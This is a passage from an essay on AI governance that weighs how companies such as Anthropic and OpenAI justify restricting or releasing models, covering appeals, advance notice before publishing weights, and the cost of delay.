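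Enforcement is no better for releases. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3. In 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that by then the company had described the abilities that would call for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning signs it had promised. Anthropic answered that a 2024 revision had replaced the earlier policy. The company's main list of changes omitted the removal of the promise, but a document linked from the same page included it. A company that writes its own rules can change them before they bind it, whether they concern releasing a model or withholding one.

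The condition about appeals works differently for restriction and release. Someone whom Anthropic refuses access can appeal afterwards and, if she wins, get the model late. Once a model's weights are published, winning an appeal can't protect the people they endanger, so the company would need to announce its plan, publish its test results and give outsiders time to object before the release. If the company hosts the model instead, appeals can come after release, provided that it can withdraw the model before the harm becomes serious. Like the victims of a delay, the people a release might harm are unknown beforehand, so a regulator or a body representing hospitals would have to object for them.

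Accelerationists will rightly reply that waiting for objections is itself a delay, which may do great harm. On the earlier assumptions, including that 5% of a delay reaches patients, a two-week wait for a model with broad medical uses would lead to about 11,900 deaths. So the full procedure, including hearings, makes sense only for models that could do harm on a comparable scale, and not for a slightly better spelling checker.

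The conditions also apply to restrictions and releases in different circumstances. A restriction has to meet them only when the company is acting as a gatekeeper; otherwise, meeting them is courteous but not required. For example, a hobbyist who would have enjoyed using GPT-6.1 Astra could not say that OpenAI had wronged him if it had shelved the model and told nobody. But if the company had published the weights of a dangerous model without giving a reason, everyone it put at serious risk could say that it had wronged them.
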